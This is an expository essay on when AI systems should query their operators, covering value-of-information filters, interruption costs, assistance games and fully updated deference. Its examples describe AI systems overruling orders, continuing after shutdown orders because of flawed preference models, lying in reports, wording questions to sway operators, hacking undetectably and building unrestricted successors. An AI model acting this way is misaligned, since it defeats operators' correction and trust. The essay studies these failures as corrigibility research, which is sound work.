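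More questions may not help if the answers can't express enough. *Assistance games* are models in which a machine helps a person whose preferences only she knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that when the person has fewer possible actions than possible preferences, and the world adapts to what she and the machine have done, there are games in which no learning method catches up with the best the pair could have achieved in hindsight. With two possible actions and three or more possible preferences, the shortfall can be at least T/6 after T rounds. A person who can only answer "yes" or "no" would be in this position if each round called for a new preference and allowed only one answer.

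### When the hypotheses agree and are wrong

The guarantees for learners that ask questions all require the possibilities the learner considers to include the truth in some form, whether that is the true model of the world, the mentor's true policy, or a grain of truth in a probability distribution. Questions can still become rare when the truth is missing.

The brightness-only system, for example, settled on one of its thirty cut-offs after four questions, far below the KWIK bound of 29. But that cut-off was wrong, and with no other hypotheses left to disagree with it, the system would never have asked another question.

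Query rates can fall for other reasons too. Ebtekar and Cohen's random handovers follow a schedule that depends only on the step number, so they would become rare even if the agent had learned nothing. Training can also discourage a system from asking.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a closely related problem in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can obey or do what it thinks she would really prefer. If 20% of her orders are mistakes, an obedient robot does the wrong thing 20% of the time. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that works out her preferences from her past orders can do better, because it can overrule some of the mistakes.

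This advantage can disappear if the robot is wrong about what its owner might care about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and fuel, and its owner keeps ordering it to take a longer route that avoids a school. None of the robot's hypotheses makes the detour a good idea, so it may treat each order as another mistake. The more consistently she gives the order, the higher it estimates her error rate, and eventually it goes past the school without asking her.

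Milli and colleagues also looked for warning signs of a flawed model. A robot that considers the right features can usually find a set of preferences that would make a single order sensible, so it should obey at the beginning, when it has little other evidence. If it would overrule its first orders, its model is probably missing something. They concluded that robots should sometimes use their own judgement but "err on the side of obedience".

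Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines shutdown orders. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an earlier name for an assistance game. A robot in such a game has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey constructed examples in which a mistake in the robot's model of human preferences removes this reason.

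For example, suppose a programmer meant to include the possibility that continuing is worth −50 to the operators, but the robot considers only the values 2 and 10. An order to stop might lead it to conclude that the value is 2. The robot would then have taken the order into account, but it would still continue, because 2 is better than the 0 it would get by stopping.

### Fully updated deference

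Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more general version of this worry, which he calls the problem of "fully updated deference". He objects to the idea that a system will keep consulting people as long as it is uncertain about what they want.

The argument starts from a system that knows its goal is to satisfy its operators, but doesn't know exactly what would satisfy them. Since they know more about this than it does, it has a reason to ask them questions and accept their corrections. It can learn from their answers, their past decisions and everything else it observes about them, and the more it learns, the less they have left to tell it. At some point it expects that nothing they could say would change its plans, so it has no reason to ask. If it accepted corrections only because they were informative, it no longer has a reason to accept those either.

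For example, suppose deleting some old files is worth 1 if nobody needs them and −10 if somebody does, while leaving them alone is worth 0. The system assigns probability p to somebody needing them. If p is 20%, deleting them without asking has an expected value of −1.2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.8, because the system deletes the files only if the operator says that nobody needs them. When p is small enough that the system would otherwise delete the files without asking, asking improves the expected value by 10p. If interrupting the operator subtracts 0.05 from the value, the system stops asking once p falls below 0.5%.

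This is sensible if p is accurate. If the system has misunderstood what "needs" means to the operators, it will still stop asking at the same point and delete the files. An operator who foresees this may try to stop it, but if the system fully expected her to object, her objection gives it no new evidence.

A system that rarely asks questions may know what people want or may be wrongly confident that it does, and the lack of questions doesn't show which. There is nothing wrong with the first case. A good human assistant also asks fewer questions after a few years in the job, and Milli and colleagues' result supports the view that an assistant who understands her employer well should sometimes overrule a careless instruction. But people want the system to accept corrections partly because they may have made a mistake when they built it, and if they did, its confidence is no evidence that it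 is right.

Designers could try to keep the system from ever becoming fully confident. Operators change their minds, and new jobs raise new issues, so there will usually be something left to learn. Designers could also have the system reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". But the system has no reason to ask about this uncertainty unless it believes its operators can help, and it may think they haven't thought of the missing consideration either. And if it asks whenever its whole list of hypotheses might be wrong, it could need exponentially many queries, as in agnostic KWIK.

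Cohen and Hutter's agent never loses its caution about unprecedented events, because ordinary experience can't distinguish the true world from a copy in which such events turn out badly. Its questions become rare because it learns to get good results without doing anything unprecedented. However, it can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their own version won't achieve a good outcome if doing so requires abilities that no mentor has. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

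Designers can also make deference independent of what the system believes. Carey argued that obedience to shutdown orders should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified part of the system, instead of its whole model of human preferences. A fixed rule that certain actions need an operator's permission works similarly, provided the system can't get around it. The system has to ask even if it is sure of the answer. The drawback is that these requests don't become rarer as it learns.

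Operators can also check some of the decisions that the system didn't ask about. Suppose 5% of the photographs that reach the brightness-only system show an empty forest in bright sunshine, and an operator labels a random 1% of all photographs. On average, the first sunny forest she saw would be the 20th photograph she labelled, by which time the system would have processed about 2,000. Her label would contradict the only hypothesis the system had left, proving that the correct one had never been on its list.

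This takes little effort, but the system would already have made about a hundred mistakes by then. It also works only for situations that come up reasonably often. If that kind of troublesome photograph appeared once in a million, the same 1% check would take about 100 million photographs to find one.

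## How could a system pick out the ambiguities its operators care about?

Soares imagined a system that spends two weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before it asks about brains. These questions all address real gaps in its training examples, which don't show whether wind, elevation or the lack of a brain changes how much a happy person counts. People can easily tell which question should come first, but the system may not be able to. Soares thought that research on how humans learn concepts from very few examples might help, or that somebody might find a compact rule for identifying ambiguities.

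A system's filter is whatever rule it uses to decide which ambiguities to ask about. A system with a good filter would ask about brains on the first morning and probably never mention the wind.

### What an answer is worth

The standard filter comes from decision theory, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The system should ask a question if it expects the answer to improve its choice of plan by more than the interruption costs. The expected improvement is called the value of information:

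VOI = Σ P(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. EU(a) is the expected value of plan a, and EU(a | y) is its expected value given answer y. The first term is the expected value if the system gets the answer before choosing a plan, and the second is the expected value if it chooses now. If an interruption reduces value by c, the system queries the operator when VOI is greater than c.

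Suppose an operator tells a system to move some customer records to a new server. She may want the originals kept as a backup or erased. The system estimates a 20% chance that she wants them kept, and it scores the outcomes as follows (the numbers are made up).

| Plan | She wants the originals kept (20%) | She wants them erased (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records, keep the originals | 10 | 6 | 6.8 |
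| Copy the records, erase the originals | −90 | 10 | −10 |

Without asking, the system would keep the originals, with an expected value of 6.8. If it asks first, it gets 10 whichever answer she gives, so the answer is worth 3.2. If interrupting her subtracts 1, the system should ask. Erasing the wrong files would be a disaster, but the answer is worth far less than 100 because the system already has a safe plan, and asking would only save her from some unwanted clutter.

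A question isn't worth asking if its answer can't affect the plan. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more precisely that a question has no positive information value if the answer wouldn't change the system's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. A system that would carry out the same plan in any wind can therefore skip questions about wind. Authorisation is included because a system may be sure that its operator would agree and still need her permission.

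The operator may also be able to correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting now and letting the user correct it. Suppose erased records stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. Erasing them by mistake is then only a nuisance, with a value of perhaps 7 instead of −90. The expected value of erasing them rises to 9.4 and the operator's answer is worth only 0.6, so the system should go ahead without asking.

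Now suppose the system calculates as if there were a recycle bin, but there isn't one. It gets the same result as before, so it erases the originals without asking. The true expected value of erasing them is −10, while asking would have given 9 after subtracting a penalty for the interruption. The system used the right formula and probability and identified the right question, but it didn't ask because one of its four estimates of the stakes was wrong.

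The opposite mistake does much less harm. If there is a bin and the system doesn't know about it, the operator answers an unnecessary question, a loss of 1. Designers could therefore tell the system to assume the worst whenever it is unsure of the stakes. But if it did so for thousands of ambiguities, it would again ask about things operators don't care about, such as wind patterns.

The formula works in some practical settings. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to language-model agents playing 20 Questions, diagnosing patients, booking flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high. In most of these tasks, it is fairly clear how bad a mistake would be, but it's much harder to say how bad a system should rate a plan in which the people have no brains if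 nobody has told it that brains matter. The filter may therefore need the knowledge it is supposed to collect.

Even with perfect estimates, the formula doesn't limit the number of questions. If a system finds 500 ambiguities a day, and each answer is worth 3.2 while the operator's time to give it is worth 1, the system will ask all 500 questions. Greater capability can make this worse by raising the stakes. If a system handles ten times as many records and the stakes in the recycle-bin example grow tenfold, the answer is worth 6 instead of 0.6. The operator's time is still worth 1, so the system should now ask a question it could previously skip.

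### What an interruption costs

How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the operator is doing. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. The value of each option depended on whether she wanted the help, and LookOut chose the one with the highest expected value.

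Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0 if she wants help and 1 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it gets the right result but is a slight nuisance. LookOut should do nothing if the probability that she wants help is below 20%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If she is busier and asking is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 40% and 60%. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask.

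When interruptions are more disruptive, LookOut therefore asks less often. It used to ask at both 30% and 70%, but now it does nothing at 30% and goes ahead without her approval at 70%. Horvitz points out that deep concentration also makes an unwanted action more disruptive, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. But if a system works in the background, a busy operator may not notice an unwanted action until much later.

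Delaying a question can be better than dropping it. Horvitz found that people reading longer messages preferred LookOut, a calendar assistant, to wait longer before offering help, so the program could delay its offer accordingly. This works for calendars, but a system halfway through moving a database may not be able to wait until its operator is available.

Horvitz and Apacible estimated c in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003) by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid being disturbed in different states. The expected cost is the sum of each state's price multiplied by its probability. If an operator would pay $5 when concentrating and $1 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that she is concentrating, the expected cost of an interruption is $2.20.

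Horvitz and Apacible then trained models to recognise these states from computer activity, calendars, sound and video. For two people, the models correctly classified interruption costs as low, medium or high 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common state. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the test cases were two-second slices chosen at random from the same five hours of recordings as the training cases. When they swapped the two people's models, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, below that of always guessing the most common state.

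A system would therefore need data on each operator. In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible used pop-ups to ask people whether they were busy. After several weeks, models for four people were right 70% to 87% of the time, based on 470 to 2,365 cases per person. The participants said the pop-ups were somewhat annoying.

Some questions also burden operators more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts an agent's questions and adds penalties, scored by a language model, for those that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. This measure is closer to the query load than a simple count. The paper also gives agents an interruption budget that controls how often they ask.

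With a strict budget, the load stays manageable by definition. If an operator has time for 50 of the 500 daily questions, the system can raise c until only 50 pass. But the other 450 questions would have been worth asking if she had the time, and the system has to decide them without her. The budget also makes the ranking more important. A system that underestimates the importance of brains by a factor of ten might still ask about them when c is low, but probably won't when only the top tenth of questions get through.

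### Asking about side effects

Calculating the value of information requires probabilities, and a system often has no good basis for them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a method that doesn't need them. In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. The slower routes all require opening a closed door, and some also require moving a box. The robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind, so it treats each one as forbidden until she allows it.

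The robot first works out which features could matter to its plans. It considers different combinations of permissions, finds the best plan for each, and notes what that plan would change. The carpet, the door and two of the boxes each appear in at least one of these plans. A third box and another door never do, so the robot needn't ask about them. These are the features the robot would have a reason to change, whether or not the user cares about them. It will ask about an old carpet the user was going to throw away, but not about a priceless vase nowhere near its route.

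Some questions are useful only together. Permission to move a box doesn't help the robot unless it may also open the door, so a system that valued each question separately might give both a value of zero. Zhang and colleagues instead let the robot ask about a set of up to k features at once. The robot chooses the set that minimizes its maximum regret, much as Regan and Boutilier's system chooses a plan, but regret here means how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set.

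For example, suppose the robot already has a safe route and can ask about one feature. Crossing the carpet would save 12 minutes, and moving a box on another route would save 9. If it asks about the carpet, its regret is at most 9 minutes, which happens when the carpet is forbidden but moving the box would have been allowed. If it asks about the box, its regret could be 12 minutes, because the box might be forbidden and the carpet allowed. To minimize its worst-case regret, it asks about the carpet, and it would do so even if people almost never let robots drive over their carpets. If there were a 1% chance that the operator would allow the carpet and a 90% chance that they would allow the box, the expected savings would be 0.12 minutes for the carpet question and 8.1 for the box question. Ignoring the probabilities is sensible only if the system doesn't know them.

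In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a small grid, the method always found a query with the smallest possible maximum regret, and it was faster than checking every option. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets. Even choosing at random worked well when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

The calculations could become a problem for more capable systems. In the worst case, the robot has to find a plan for every combination of relevant features, which means 1,024 plans for ten features and about a trillion for forty. Approximations can make this faster. They make the robot's questions less useful but don't make it less safe, because it still changes only what the user has allowed.

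The method assumes a complete list of features and a complete model of how the robot's actions affect them. If the vase isn't on the list, the robot has no rule against breaking it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) argues that designers can't practically identify all such side effects in advance, because people use these systems in many different settings.

A system could write the list of features itself, and it would then treat every feature it added as forbidden until the user allowed it. This is good for safety but could greatly increase the query rate. A robot disturbs the air whenever it moves, so if its list included air currents, every route would change a forbidden feature and the robot would have to ask the user before moving.

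### Splitting the candidates

A language model can list possible interpretations without special preparation. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this ability to choose which questions to ask. The model first generates a sample of different solutions that all fit the instructions so far. It then writes several possible questions and works out the answers each solution implies. It asks the user the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

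They tested this on a ten-round version of 20 Questions in which the model had to identify an animal. In each round, it listed 20 animals that fitted the previous answers and compared how much information five questions would give. If ten of the 20 animals are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" gives one bit, while "Is it a penguin?" gives only about 0.29 bits if one of them is a penguin. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo got closer to the right animal with this method than when it wrote a single question, or wrote five and picked the one it judged best.

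The method also improved accuracy on programming tasks, where the "questions" were test cases and the answers came from running a correct reference program. In both experiments, the gains were smaller for more capable models, perhaps because they asked better questions without it. No people answered questions in either experiment, and the method doesn't account for users who give a wrong answer or don't know.

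Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all the sampled solutions as equally likely. In the animal game, this worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which favoured the wrong animals. The method needs very little else in advance and is designed for a system that generates its own list of solutions. But that list is only a sample, so it can miss some. If a model writes 20 programs to sort customers by name and all of them put "Ångström" after "Zhang", no question about Swedish names will distinguish between them. Asking the model for a "diverse and representative" list of animals raised a measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten samples, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

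The method also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Suppose a system samples 20 plans for making people happy. Ten of them involve a west wind, and one involves people without brains. The question about wind divides the plans evenly and gives one bit of information, while the question about brains gives 0.29 bits. The system would ask about the wind first, as in Soares's example.

Designers could combine the sampled plans with estimates of the stakes. If those estimates were right, ranking the ambiguities by value of information would put brains first. Designers would also need the estimates to decide when the system should stop asking. Kobalczyk and colleagues give a method for choosing the next question but leave open how a system should recognise that it has asked enough.

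### Who pays for a wrong guess

A filter that works well on average can work badly for unusual people. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), study this with a model in which each user has n yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals also depart from their group's taste on each preference with some probability. The system asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's score is

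n − k − B

so a question costs her as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 95% of users belong to the larger group, and everyone agrees with their own group. If the system asks nothing and assumes that every user has the majority's preferences, 95% of users score 10 and the rest score 0, for an average of 9.5. If it asks one question, it learns which group the user belongs to, and everyone scores 9. A system that maximises the average score therefore shouldn't ask, even though 5% of users then get nothing they wanted.

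Asking can also fail to help the minority. If individuals depart from their group's taste 10% of the time, 9.5% of all users are in the majority but give the unusual answer to a particular question, and only 4.5% are in the minority and give it. A user who gives that answer still has a 68% chance of belonging to the majority, so the system should still guess that she does. She would have to answer at least one more question before the system changed its guesses.

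A more capable system can get much more out of each question if it takes on jobs that involve more preferences and those preferences are closely related. If everyone agrees with their group, a single question raises the average score whenever the smaller group's share times the number of preferences is more than 1. For a group of 5%, this means more than 20 preferences. With 100 preferences, guessing without asking gets five wrong per user on average, and one question avoids all of these errors.

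Park and colleagues also consider designers who care about inequality as well as the average score. They used a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as liked. When each question lowered the score by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess, asking about four kinds gave the highest average. The best number of kinds to ask about rose to nine and then to all ten as they put more weight on the people who did worst.

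However, everyone in this dataset likes exactly two of the ten kinds of sushi. A system that asked nothing and assumed nobody liked any of them would make two mistakes per person, so everyone would score 8. After answering all ten questions, everyone scores 7. The benefit of extra questions therefore depends on how the system guesses, and the data don't show that people with unusual tastes always need more of them. In the theoretical model, too, the best number of questions first rises and then falls as concern for equality grows.

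The main model assumes that the system knows how common each combination of preferences is. This is reasonable for sushi, but a system that makes its own list may include distinctions that nobody has collected opinions about. For those, it would have no majority view to use as a guess and wouldn't know how many people its guess would hurt. The model also gives every preference the same weight, so wrong guesses about brains and about the wind each lower a user's score by one point.

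## Does picking the relevant ambiguities already require knowing human values?

The filters described so far could rank questions about brains above questions about wind only if the system already had some idea of the stakes. This looks circular, because the system asks questions to learn what its operators value, but it seems to need that knowledge to choose which questions to ask.

The argument has four premises:

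1. A capable system represents far more distinctions than it can ask its operators about.
2. It therefore has to settle most of them without asking.
3. It can safely do this only if it has grounds for thinking that the operators don't care how it settles them.
4. Such grounds are knowledge of what the operators value.

A filter therefore needs some knowledge of people's values, but it is unclear how much. On the strong reading, it needs the same values that the questions were meant to teach it, so a system can't choose its questions well until it hardly needs to ask them. That would badly undermine queries as a protection. On the weak reading, the filter needs only a rough guide to what people care about, as long as the guide rarely misses a serious concern. Building such a guide would still be a difficult engineering problem.

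### How solid the premises are

The first premise may not hold, because a single question can cover thousands of features if the operator understands the description of the group.

The third is too strict. A system can also leave a distinction alone because its plan doesn't affect it, as with the priceless vase nowhere near the robot's route, or because the operator can easily undo the change. Even these seemingly factual conditions can depend on human values. If a system moves a file and then moves it back, the contents are the same but the creation date may be different. Whether that counts as undoing the change depends on whether anybody cares about creation dates.

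The fourth premise is true, and the earlier model with 10,000 features illustrates how much knowledge is involved. Ruling out all but 100 features lowered the bound from 114 answers to 47, so the filter supplied 67 bits, more than half of the information about which features matter, before the operator answered anything.

Sixty-seven bits is a lot of information, but the system doesn't have to get it from the operator. If it has another good source, there is no circularity and the strong conclusion doesn't follow.

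### What watching people can't settle

A system could learn about human values from people's behaviour, but it would also need further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which measures how good each action is in each situation, plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

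Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose an operator never opens a folder of old contracts. She may not care about it, or she may care a lot and be forgetful. She may also want to destroy it but be very bad at acting on that wish. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

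They found that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The natural response of preferring simple explanations therefore doesn't rule out absurd ones. One is that the person always wants to do exactly what she is doing. Another is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Each takes barely more code than a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation can also be changed so that she values everything the opposite way and her planner is reversed to match, which adds little more than a couple of minus signs.

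The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would need many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

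This is a problem for a filter that watches an operator and concludes that she doesn't care about old contracts. But it doesn't establish the strong conclusion, because the theorem covers everything a person does, including answering questions. Without assumptions, her saying "no, I don't mind" would be as uninformative as the rest of her behaviour. Any system that queries its operators already has to assume that they usually mean what they say, and similar assumptions could also let it learn from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann were hopeful about this because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when she is being irrational, so they must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation.

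A filter can also work with a worse explanation of the operator's preferences than a system that acts without asking. Suppose the explanation reverses all her preferences but correctly identifies which features matter to her. The filter would still select the right questions, and the system could learn the right direction by taking her answers at face value. An explanation on which she wants nothing is much worse, because the filter would then never select any questions.

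Looking at how people think might further narrow down what they want. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, having decided from his confident play that his hand is even better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Somebody who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

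### Knowing what matters may not be enough

Even perfect knowledge of the operators' values wouldn't guarantee a good filter. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett tells a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. It knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't work out that the bomb would come along.

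The designers build a new robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 finishes proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

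This is the frame problem, in the broad sense that many philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes Jerry Fodor's version, which is about how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started to act. Dennett argued that better knowledge wouldn't solve the problem. R1D1, the robot in his example, could know the correct probabilities that the bomb will stay on the wagon (99.7%) and that the room will contain no live elephants (99.9996%), and still not act in time.

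These robots lack a quick way to get from a goal to the facts that bear on it, but none of them has the wrong values. The story therefore doesn't support the strong conclusion, though it does add a separate requirement that the filter be fast. If a filter takes a millisecond to check whether one feature matters, it can check a million in about 17 minutes, which is fine when the task isn't urgent. Checking every pair of those features, in case some matter only in combination, would take about 16 years.

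People skip most irrelevant possibilities without listing them. Dennett quotes an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which someone is given the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. The person suggests a bridge, then a helicopter, and on hearing the solution objects that the boat might leak. Anyone used to puzzles knows to ignore leaks, but a leak would be a serious concern on a real expedition, so a filter can't just use a fixed list of things people care about.

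The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a related argument that people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves will, by default, fail to think of some of the questions they need to ask. He says they can't solve this by asking the system what to ask, because they would need to know what matters to judge its answer. An operator who asks "have you left out anything I'd care about?" has the same difficulty. The system will use its filter to answer, so it will again leave out anything the filter wrongly dropped.

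### A good model of people

Soares suggested that a good model of humans may already settle the question of brains and breezes. This looks more convincing now than in 2015, because a language model trained on human writing can easily identify which one people care about more. Such general knowledge could supply many of the 67 bits without any queries to the operator.

The remaining problem is getting the system to act on what it knows about human values. Soares points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives anyway. He sketches a design in which programmers label one part of the system's world model as the "model of the operator" and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part. The system then adjusts its ratings of outcomes to match those preferences. The label has to stay on the right part even if the system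 comes to represent the operator as a collection of cells or atoms.

The rules for extracting preferences are also easy to get wrong. In one of Soares's examples, the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the savings to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, she may be happier with the lie. A filter that predicts her reaction to what she sees, instead of to what happened, would not flag the friend's safety as worth a question.

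Questions can also influence the operator. If a system scores better when her preferences are easy to satisfy, it has an incentive to ask questions in ways that make her preferences easier to satisfy. "Shall I clear out this obsolete clutter?" will probably get more yeses than "Shall I delete these 212 records?" Soares notes that designers can't simply forbid the system to affect its operator, because every query affects her in some way.

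Designers could limit the damage by using the model of the operator only to choose questions and letting her answers decide what happens. A mistake in the model could then do harm only by keeping the system from asking, much as a mistaken model removed the robot's reason to obey in Carey's shutdown examples.

### Learning from a few examples

Soares recommended research on human concept learning, including a 2011 paper by Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. In one of their examples, a child sees three different horses and hears the word "horse" each time. The word could mean all horses, all horses except Clydesdales, or all animals.

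If the word meant all animals, three random examples would be unlikely to all be horses. If one in twenty of the animals the child might have seen is a horse, the chance is 1 in 8,000. "All horses except Clydesdales" fits the examples slightly better than "all horses" does, but it would be an odd thing to have a word for. The child therefore starts by giving it a very low probability, and gets the right meaning without asking about Clydesdales.

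Coincidences are less helpful for finding out whether brains matter. Nearly everything that looks like a happy person has a brain, so real examples would look the same whether or not brains matter. Nearly everybody also lives below 5,000 metres, so the examples don't show whether elevation matters either. Only the learner's initial sense of which categories are natural can distinguish the case of brains from that of elevation.

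Reasoning from coincidences can also backfire. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and the army's twenty photographs of tanks all show sunshine. If the photographs were independent, the odds against this would be about a million to one, so the system might conclude that the army only wants to find tanks in sunshine. But if the photographer took all twenty on the same day, the chance was one in two. To avoid this mistake, the system needs to understand how people collect examples.

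Children learn words quickly because they and the adults around them have similar ideas about which categories are worth naming. This favours the weak conclusion that a filter may need a lot of background knowledge about people in general, but much less about a particular operator's values.

### Screening is easier than valuing

Deciding whether an operator might care about something is easier than deciding how much it is worth to her. A filter that passes 100 features when only ten matter is still very useful, even though it is wrong about 90 of them. A system that acts without asking has to get the trade-offs right, such as how much privacy its operator would give up for a given gain in speed.

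*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives some theoretical support for relying on rough knowledge. It describes an agent with five separate objectives, ranked by strict priority instead of combined into a single score: deference, keeping people's access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. None of the safety objectives is a complete account of what people value. The agent learns each objective only approximately, but the paper still proves an upper limit on the probability that it violates any of the safety properties.

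This result is about mean squared error, however, and an average can hide the mistakes that are most important for a filter to avoid. Suppose a system scores the relevance of 10,000 features from 0 to 1. It gives one very important feature a 0 when the right score is 1, and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, even if the feature it got wrong is brains.

Small miss rates also add up. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each concern, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of catching every concern when there are ten. With a thousand concerns, it will miss ten on average, which is especially dangerous if values are fragile.

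### Improving the filter in rounds

A filter can start out poor if it improves with use. A system could begin with coarse questions about whole groups of features, and use the answers to guess what else to ask about. For example, an operator who needs creation dates for an audit probably needs the access logs too. Dennett thought people manage in a similar way, planning sloppily but checking their progress often and remembering stories about other people's mistakes.

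Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, doubted that a system could bootstrap itself like this. His post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) discusses amplification, a plan by Paul Christiano. A human overseer breaks a job into small pieces, many assistants work on them, and a new system learns to imitate the whole group. The process then repeats with the new system as the assistant. The pieces are small partly for security, because a large and complicated input might mislead or manipulate the overseer.

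Dai argued that splitting a task into small pieces makes ambiguities hard to notice. Someone with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings. Similarly, an overseer who sees only fragments of a task would take instructions too literally without realising it. People detect ambiguities using knowledge they can't put into words, and they may be able to apply it only when they consider the whole task.

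Another participant suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to train overseers to find ambiguities. Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing an algorithm that models humans and reliably detects errors in its own model. He thought that overseers who can't use their natural abilities are just "human transistors" carrying out somebody else's program.

Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped to start with a core that doesn't work against its user and that would get better at modelling her and detecting ambiguities as amplification continues. He described a "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough to what people want and stays open to correction would reach a good outcome despite its early mistakes.

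They tested this on an example in which a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into her bank undetectably because it doesn't know this is against her morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid, and he didn't think it was severe enough to push the system out of the basin. He would have been more worried if the system had hidden the hack to avoid being corrected, or cut back on its usual reports to her.

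The word "undetectably" is a problem for Christiano's view. Suppose a filter initially misses 32 concerns, and each round of questions and complaints uncovers half of those that remain. After five rounds it misses only one. But if ten of the 32 involve things the user never sees, and the system doesn't recognise that they matter, the number missed will never fall below ten. Honest reports would help, but no report can cover everything a system did, so the system would need a filter to decide what to include. Still, Christiano is right that people don't need a system to recognise every error on the first day, but they do need it to find the serious ones before they cause irreversible harm.

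### Counting the misses

Dai and Christiano both wanted experiments. Measuring how often a filter misses concerns that operators later call serious would be the most useful way to choose between the strong and weak conclusions.

Researchers could ask the operators of about a hundred office jobs to list their serious concerns, hide the lists from the system, and count how many of these concerns the system would have asked about or protected anyway. If a filter with only general knowledge of people catches nearly all of them, the strong conclusion is wrong for jobs like these. If the filter does well only after researchers have given it so much information about the operators that few questions are left to ask, that would be good evidence for the strong conclusion.

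This wouldn't cover concerns that nobody thought to list. To find those, operators would have to check the distinctions that the filter dropped. If they checked 3,000 at random and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the dropped distinctions are serious. But a filter that drops 9,900 distinctions per job could then be missing nearly ten serious ones each time. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than one per hundred jobs, they would need about three million checks. At thirty seconds each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

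Following up on finished jobs would take far less work. If 300 in a row led to no serious complaints, operators could be 95% confident that fewer than one job in a hundred goes seriously wrong, provided they notice when one does. Noticing a problem such as a missing audit record could take years. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for each more capable system, because it would take on different jobs and drop features that the previous system never represented.

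## Can predicted answers replace most of the questions?

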